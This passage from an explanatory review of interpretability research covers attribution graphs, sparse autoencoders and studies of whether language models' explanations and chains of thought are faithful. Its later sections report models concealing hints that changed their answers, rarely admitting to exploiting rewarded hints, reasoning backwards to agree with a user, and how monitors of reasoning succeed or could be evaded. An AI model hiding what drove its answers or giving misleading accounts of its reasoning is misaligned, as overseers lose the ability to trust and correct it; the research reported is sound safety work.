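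To study one prompt, the researchers therefore make a corrected copy. They keep the original model's attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, and add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position. The copy then reproduces the original's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

An *attribution graph* shows the computation in this copy. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which are called error nodes. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

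$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented case, a feature that promotes "Austin" might get 4 from "Texas" features, 2 from "capital" features, 1 from "Dallas" features and 1 from error nodes. An eighth of its input would then come from something nobody can read, because error nodes have no incoming edges to follow back.

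Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, but the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and a graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

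People then group the remaining features by hand, which takes a lot of judgment. The team found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a single "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger transcoders tended to be even narrower. Grouping features makes the graph readable but hides the differences between them.

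Finally, the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. If the graph is right, suppressing one group of features should weaken the groups that depend on it and change the output accordingly. Across many pairs of features, the predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. The predictions were fairly good for features a few layers later and much worse for features further on.

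### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin".

The output alone can't show whether the model went through Texas or took a shortcut by linking Dallas to Austin directly.

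The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers label "say a capital". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin", and each also raises the score of "Austin" directly. The shortcut consists of direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

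The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the real model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual strength:

- **"Dallas".** The "Texas" and "say Austin" groups weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.
- **"Capital".** The "say a capital" and "say Austin" groups weakened, while "Texas" hardly changed.
- **"Say a capital".** The model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

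The changes in the model's output are the most valuable part of this evidence because the method does not guarantee that they will agree with the graph. Some of the effects on earlier features agree automatically, since the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer.

To test the "Texas" step, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that went through "California" to "Sacramento". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

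The prompt still said Dallas, so a model that relied only on the shortcut should still have answered "Austin". The result is good evidence that the model has an internal step for the state and uses it to choose the capital. It also shows that the features for California work in the same circuit as those for Texas. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

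The experiment doesn't show how much of the normal preference for "Austin" came through Texas and how much came from the shortcut, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate "California". The diagram also leaves out a lot. One "Texas" feature responds to Texan law and government, which has little to do with this question, and a feature in the late layers makes "Austin" less likely just when it is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this adjust the model's confidence.

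### How much the graphs capture

The Dallas prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with about 235 features active per token. The error for the 18-layer model was 11.5%. These errors measure how far the predicted vectors are from the real ones, so they don't translate directly into a share of the reasons for an answer. A closer measure is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the words of the prompt, which was about 61% in one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs. The rest traced back to error nodes.

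Error nodes sometimes hide the part of the computation being studied. The researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and misspellings, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also can't explain why attention heads attend where they do, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to the right option. It couldn't show how the model identified 1945 as right, because that affected where the heads attended. Similarly, in the Dallas case, the graph shows what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why it moved.

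Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature can matter because something suppressed it. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Explaining why the model invented an answer may require explaining why those default features were inactive.

Someone with practice can spot the main mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the experiments to check it. Anthropic estimated a few hours of effort per circuit for prompts of only tens of words, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

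Larger models also need much larger transcoders. Barez and colleagues give a formula for the number of weights in a cross-layer transcoder,

$$\frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $e$ is the number of features per layer divided by $d$. For Gemma 4 31B, with 60 layers, a width of 5,376 and $e$ set to 32, this comes to about 1.75 trillion weights, 57 times as many as in the model itself. Most of them come from the connections between pairs of layers, which is why the depth appears squared.

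Newer tools have mostly made the methods easier to use. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for tracing circuits in open-weight models, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, then used attribution graphs to repeat and extend the original work, and published the results on the website Neuronpedia. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues could still list only a few applications of cross-layer transcoders.

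Some of the progress comes from describing activations in less detail. An ordinary SAE produces a separate list of features for every token, which is unmanageable for a long conversation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der and colleagues averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary features, which often reveal specific words.

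Another approach changes the model instead of the tool. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning that makes each attention head attend to only a few tokens, which simplifies attribution graphs with little loss of performance. Other researchers train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. These models have much smaller circuits, but the method is hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

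### Readable features in untrained networks

SAEs are meant to find what a network has learned, so they should find very little in an untrained one. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the SAEs' reconstruction scores were often similar. In the smallest models, the trained versions did better.

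The explanation may be that even in a network with random weights, every occurrence of "short" starts from the same vector, and the layers don't completely scramble it. An SAE can then find a direction for the word, and a judge will rate "the word 'short'" as an excellent description. To test this, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

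The paper also contains a partial defence of SAEs. For each feature, the researchers used entropy to measure how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight has three bits. In trained models, but not in random ones, features became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers, as one would expect if the trained models were building more abstract concepts.

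High labelling scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. This problem affects the Dallas result much less. A random network might well yield a feature for the word "Dallas", but it has no information about which state Dallas is in, so swapping two of its features would not produce the right capital.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that false positives affect many other methods too. The title comes from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the scientists had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% false-positive rate, 1,000 tests on pure noise should give about 50 positive results.

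The paper reproduces the mistake on 300 sentences from film reviews, using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations but not the classifier's success, because traces of words like "terrible" can survive in random activations. That success shows only that the activations contain information about sentiment, not that the network works it out.

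The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and report only the results that go beyond what those versions produce. Researchers can randomise the whole network or one block of layers, or use a checkpoint from partway through training, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out. This is easy to do with a neural network, so researchers have little excuse for omitting it.

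### Several descriptions of the same network

Several explanations of a trained network can fit equally well, and comparing it with a random network doesn't help choose between them. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available data can't determine its value, and SAE features often seem to be like this. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and training data but different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot.

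Broad groups of SAE features are more stable than single features, and researchers can combine results from several seeds. This helps, but rare features may matter most to someone looking for an unusual behaviour. In another approach, researchers fine-tune the model together with its SAE so that the feature directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Each set of activations then has only one description. However, the result describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

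Circuits can also be non-identifiable, because of what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination. Suppose each of the two routes to "Austin" were strong enough to produce the answer alone. A program that searched for the smallest sufficient circuit might report either one. Switching off either route would leave the answer unchanged, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Real networks have plenty of this redundancy, such as the alternative recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible circuits for one behaviour.

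More specific interventions can reduce the ambiguity. If researchers replace "Texas" with "California", the model should answer "Sacramento" if it depends on the two-step route and "Austin" if the shortcut is enough. If both routes are active, the answer will depend on how strong the replacement is. Researchers could learn something about the balance between the routes by gradually strengthening the replacement and recording when the answer changes, which they can't learn from a single successful swap.

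### Whether features help with practical tasks

Even if features are not unique, they could still be useful. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features helped classifiers recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the model's raw activations did better than classifiers that used SAE features, including on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team then gave research on SAEs a lower priority.

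Barez and colleagues also conclude that when labelled examples are available, methods trained on them often beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. This makes sense because a probe can use any direction that helps with the task, while an SAE learns its features before the task is specified.

The usual reply is that SAEs can find things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs someone to choose the concept first. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. They were surprised to find that features for those biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant. The researchers already knew about the hidden goal, however, so this is only a modest success for discovery. The reply would be stronger with more cases in which features revealed a problem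 that no one suspected and a simpler method had missed.

### The survey's assessment in November 2026

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often pick favourable examples, leave out simple comparisons and reward explanations for being persuasive. They propose judging every method on five dimensions and argue that no single dimension is enough. These dimensions also apply to the Dallas graph, though they don't assess it themselves.

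| Dimension | Question | The Dallas graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of real interventions? | Broadly yes, for the direction of the effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | Unclear, because attention and the error nodes are unexplained |
| Stability | Would another seed or wording give the same result? | The published result uses one transcoder and groups made by hand |
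| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | The swap supports the "Texas" step, but the shortcut's share is unknown |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or correct the model? | Easy to follow, though that is mainly the researchers' judgment |

Results for most circuits would be similarly mixed. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The Dallas example is also a favourable case because it involves factual recall, and they report that transcoders imitate models better on factual recall than on complex reasoning.

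The survey still recommends SAEs for open-ended exploration and calls cross-layer transcoders a powerful way to find circuits when their assumptions hold. But it advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation rather than as the model's true features. It also advises them to check a transcoder's accuracy on the model and task they are studying before drawing strong conclusions from its graphs.

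## Why a model's explanation is a new output and not a record

A model writes an explanation of an earlier answer the way it writes everything else, one token at a time. Neither its design nor its usual training ensures that the explanation describes how it reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues needed a transcoder with 30 million features and a series of experiments to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" in the prompt to the answer "Austin", although the model could have given a clear explanation within seconds.

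### What happens after "Why did you say that?"

Suppose Gemma has answered "Paris" and the user asks, "Why did you say that?" The chat software adds this question to the conversation and runs the model on the whole text. The weights are the same ones that produced "Paris", since using a model doesn't change them. The network has no log of its past computations and no mechanism for inspecting them.

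The text of the conversation carries over to the new computation, along with some numbers left from the old one. In each layer, an attention head turns the vector $x_j$ at position $j$ into a key and a value:

$$k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

(These keys and values are different from those of MLP neurons.) A head at a later position compares its query vector with the earlier keys to set its attention proportions, then applies those proportions to the values. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later text doesn't change the keys and values for the France question. The software caches them to avoid recomputing them, but it normally discards the neuron activations, the attention proportions and the residual streams.

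While writing an explanation, the model can attend to traces of its earlier internal states, but each attention head reads only keys and values from its own layer. If some information first enters Gemma's residual stream in layer 50 while the model is producing "Paris", later positions can read it only from layer 51 onwards, which leaves ten layers to turn it into a word. The lower layers can use this information only if the model writes it in its output.

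The cache also doesn't record each cause separately. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, the layer raised the scores of Paris, Lyon and Rome by 10, 9 and 6. A later position could read traces of those totals, but no entry lists how much the neuron for French cities and the neuron for capitals each contributed.

The key-value cache holds only what the weights and the text already determine. If the software deletes it and reloads the conversation, the model computes the same keys and values again, apart from rounding differences. If someone pastes in a conversation with a different model, Gemma computes its own internal states for that model's answer and can explain the answer just as fluently.

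Part of the cause of an answer may lie outside the network. If a model gives Paris a probability of 60% and Lyon 40%, and the software randomly picks Lyon, a full explanation would have to include the random number behind that pick, which the model never received.

### What training rewards

In the first stage of training, a model learns to explain things by predicting explanations that people have written. If $q$ is the text so far and $e$ is the explanation that follows it in the training data, training reduces

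$$-\log p(e \mid q).$$

This score depends only on the probability the model gives to those words. Two models that do arithmetic in completely different ways get the same score if they give the same probability to the same textbook explanation, which describes how a person would do the arithmetic.

Later training usually doesn't correct this. When people or other models rate replies, they see only the text, so they can reward an explanation for being clear or convincing but can't compare it with the model's activations. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards the final answer, so the reasoning before it only has to help produce that answer.

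### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest example of the resulting mismatch is a sum. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the circuit behind its answer, 95. They found two paths that work in parallel:

- **Approximate size.** Features for adding something near 57 help activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
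- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path is enough alone, because a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 45 or 85. Together they make 95 the most likely answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95. But the graph for the answer showed the same two paths as before, not column addition.

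The method leaves out how attention works, and some of the computation ends up in error nodes, so the graph is incomplete and could have missed a carrying step. The evidence for the last-digit path is stronger because the researchers also tested it by intervention. The same addition-table feature is active when Haiku predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

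Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add by developing whatever circuits reduced its errors, with nothing to make the explanations match the circuits. Traces of both addition paths were probably available through the cache while the model wrote about carrying, but nothing in training had required it to use them.

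Haiku isn't the only model that adds this way. According to IAIFI, a US research institute for AI and physics, MIT researchers found that other language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by a method unlike a person's or a calculator's.

### Training a model to describe itself

Developers can also train a model on explanations that are true of that model. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B. They ran the model on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether the answer changed. If the model answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that removing the hint would change the answer to B. They then trained the model to give such explanations, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

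The behaviour drifted a little anyway, so on some questions the old explanation in the training data no longer fitted what the trained model did. On those questions, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for judging the writers of Reddit posts and 63% for predicting refusals. A model that had only memorised its training explanations should have favoured explanations that fitted the old behaviour.

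The researchers also copied activations from one question into another, in the text shared by the question and the request for an explanation. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty for drifting, the correlation was 0.53. So a model can learn to base its explanation on the same internal states as its answer when training rewards this. But these explanations predict what the model would do if a hint were missing, and a model could make that prediction well without being able to describe how it adds numbers.

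### Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can help cause the answer, because the model can attend to it when generating every later token. Many researchers therefore treat it as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

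A model's explanation sometimes matches how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared examples of Haiku's reasoning with graphs of its internal computation. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Haiku wrote that the root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed it computing that root. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it claimed to use a calculator it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

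In the third case, the problem required multiplying the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed it working backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the user's answer, the reasoning arrived at the new answer each time, while the square root stayed at 8 whatever the user suggested.

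Most studies can't trace circuits, so they compare outputs. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that pushed them towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer, and wrong suggestions lowered accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks by up to 36 points. The models almost never mentioned either influence in their reasoning, and instead gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong option.

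Models trained to reason at length arrived later, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different option. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}.$$

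When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, after a correction for switches that would have happened by chance. In separate experiments, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned rewards. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

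### Different hints and different judges

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions that produced 10,276 switches. The disclosure rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

The results varied considerably with the type of hint and the method of judging. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method searched for telltale phrases first, then sent the unclear cases to three other models.

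| Hint | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, phrase search and three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

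Models disclose the professor's opinion about half the time according to the first method and almost always according to the second. The results probably differ because a phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then argues for the answer on other grounds. In a companion paper on the same data, Young (2026) concludes that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model.

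DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. The judge may also explain part of this difference, but Young's hints were more explicit, and the model's host may have updated the model between the tests.

A user who reads only the final answer learns much less. Young used a rough keyword search and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though a final answer is often only a few sentences long and omits most of the reasoning anyway.

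Even a long chain of thought may have little to do with how the model chose its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites experiments in which probes on activations showed that models settled on an answer early and kept writing as though they were still working it out.

### Recent models

In its reports on several 2025 models, Anthropic stated that hint tests were no longer informative because the models rarely used the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post on a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found otherwise. The project repeated Chen and colleagues' test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some incorrect hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never deferred to the user's opinion, but after ten examples in which a black square marked the right option, it chose a wrong option marked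 by the square on 24% of questions.

All 30 models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. A model given a correct hint might work out the answer without using the hint, and so have nothing to disclose. But when the project dropped every question that a model could sometimes answer without help, the gap was still 19 points. This is worrying for anyone who relies on disclosure, because readers have less reason to check an answer that turns out to be right.

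GPT-5 disclosed the hints fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models often followed them but rarely disclosed them. But OpenAI shows outsiders only summaries of its models' reasoning, and the summaries may have left out some disclosures.

One of the project's transcripts shows how hard it can be to judge whether an explanation is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 analysed a contract dispute at length, settled on option B, and added that the metadata also gave B, "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus judged this faithful because the reasoning mentioned the hint and used it. Claude Opus 4.8 judged it unfaithful because the legal argument would have led to B without the hint. By that logic, the hint made no difference and there was little to disclose. R1's overall disclosure rate was close to Chen and colleagues' figure with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, and much higher with Opus 4.8.

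When models act as agents, hints appear in less obvious places, such as emails they open with a tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions where people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as Slack messages. This evidence was in either the user's message or the output of a tool.

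Their standard is stricter than a mention. The reasoning has to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. If an answer matches those views in half of all cases, and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, then

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.3,$$

so 30% of all answers suit the user without any record of the decision. Every model recorded the decision less often when the views arrived through a tool, and less often when it had to infer them. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

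However, some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence. Each question had two sides, and only 43% to 58% of the answers matched. The researchers kept only cases where the model took no firm side without the cue. This helps, but it doesn't show that the cue determined which side the model took. If models ignored tool outputs more often, more of the matches in those cases would be coincidences, and it would be accurate for the reasoning to omit tailoring.

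### Why reasoning leaves things out

A model's explanation can omit something that influenced the answer without being deceptive. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that models write down statements that help them reach an answer, and that mentioning a hint often doesn't help. The hint may slightly influence each step of the reasoning, so the written argument contributes to the answer even though it leaves out the hint.

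Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since any account in words must leave out much of a transformer's computation. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. This supports their argument only to the extent that those measures are sound. The hint is also an odd thing for a chain of thought to leave out, since by the test's design it changed the answer.

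*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 LessWrong post, similarly criticizes experiments that edit the reasoning itself. Suppose someone takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you say "French", your answer doesn't follow from your stated reasoning, but it would be strange to call you dishonest. A model is in the same position when researchers insert an error into its reasoning on an easy question. The post points out that such tests measure whether the answer depends only on the written reasoning, not whether that reasoning describes the process that produced the answer.

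### When the model has to write it down

The most promising reply to the hint experiments is that their hints are too easy to use. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning. If a task needs more steps than the layers can carry out for one token, the model has to write intermediate results in the text, where people can read them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to decode. In 21,272 runs with clues the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have both hidden its steps and failed to mention the clue.

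This result relies on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. METR counts this as faithful because every step is visible, even though the model made up where the sum came from. A stricter test is whether the model admits to using the clue, and the models did this unreliably even when the clues were hard. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because the models often ignored them otherwise.

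The relaxed standard may be enough for detecting misbehaviour. METR gave another model, o3, the reasoning without the clue and had it judge whether the first model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. This accuracy is impressive, but o3 would still raise many false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, only about one alarm in 39 would be right.

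In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had similar results with Gemini models. Dhoot, in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* (2026), repeated their experiment on 11 models from six families. One hard hint stated that the correct answer was the letter (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. With simple hints, models chose the hinted wrong option without disclosing the hint 3 to 38 points more often than they chose it with no hint. With hard hints, the increase was at most 5 points.

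The models may have ignored the hard hints because decoding them took too much effort, so the result is weak evidence of how openly they would disclose hints if they had a stronger incentive to use them. Which tasks require written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models couldn't multiply large numbers without writing out the steps, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could. Even on tasks the models could do without writing out the steps, they concealed a hint in fewer than 30% of the cases where they followed one. Dhoot warns that because the models don't need to write these steps down, they could stop doing so if developers trained them against a monitor.

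Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* why OpenAI cares less about complete faithfulness than about monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning to predict what it needs to know about the model's behaviour. For example, a model doing long multiplication might skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it.

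Monitorability may not last, either. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. This may be because stronger models can do more reasoning without writing it down, though changes in training could also cause the decline.

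### How people explain their choices

Psychologists have described a similar problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments, so when asked why they did something, they work out a plausible reason and report that.

In one study, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the rightmost and only 12% the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone asked about it denied that it had mattered. In another study, participants judged a job applicant and then rated how much various details, such as a spilled cup of coffee, had influenced them. For most judgments, their ratings matched the guesses of outsiders, who could rely only on general beliefs, rather than the real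 effects.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting suspicions they voiced later. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

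Later critics disputed how much these studies prove:

- Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants had no fair chance to identify the cause. An effect that shows up only when researchers compare groups of people is invisible to someone who has been in just one group.
- Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right about the stockings. If they went from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, position affected only the order of inspection, and wasn't itself a reason for the choice.
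- Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants to recall in detail how they had decided. They then detected 80% of the swaps.

In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but that asking them about causes afterwards invites guesswork. This distinction fits the evidence on models quite well. A chain of thought that a model needs for a hard task is closer to thinking aloud. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is closer to a guess made afterwards, like the shoppers' account of the stockings.

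The hint most similar to choice blindness is a statement that the model has already given an answer. In Chen and colleagues' version, researchers write the answer into the conversation as though the model had given it, then ask the model to explain its reasoning. Models disclosed this type of hint least often in Young's test. The match isn't exact, because the test measures whether the model admits that the earlier answer influenced it, not whether it notices that it never gave that answer.

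Some of the criticisms also apply to models. Researchers can run one model on the same question with and without a hint, which they could never do with a shopper, but in each run the model has access to only one version, so Smith and Miller's objection still partly applies. Newell and Shanks's objection does too, because if a hint leads a model to examine option B more closely, and it finds a decent argument there, that argument is part of the cause of its answer.

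The comparison works less well for skills. A person who says they carried the 1 very often did carry it, because they learned addition as a series of steps to do in their head or on paper. Haiku learned the description from people who added that way, but didn't learn to add that way itself.

Shoppers have partly forgotten their state of mind when they chose by the time an interviewer asks, so some of their wrong explanations may be failures of recall. Forgetting doesn't cause a model's wrong explanations, because the software either still has the keys and values from the earlier answer in its cache, unchanged, or can recompute them from the text.

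## Which internal states a model can put into words

Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it adds, but models can report some of their internal states correctly. If someone asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, researchers can read its choice from its activations just before it answers, and can change the answer by editing those activations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) described experiments like this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They concluded that the states a model can put into words are a small part of its activity, and that the model also uses these states for reasoning it doesn't write down.

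### How the J-lens works

The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. For a single prompt, the method calculates how a tiny change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,i}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ would alter the final layer's stream at the same position and at every later one. The result is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

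These effects differ from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average them over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{passages},\; i \le j}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,j}}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}.$$

Here $L$ is the final layer and $j$ is the position where the effect appears.

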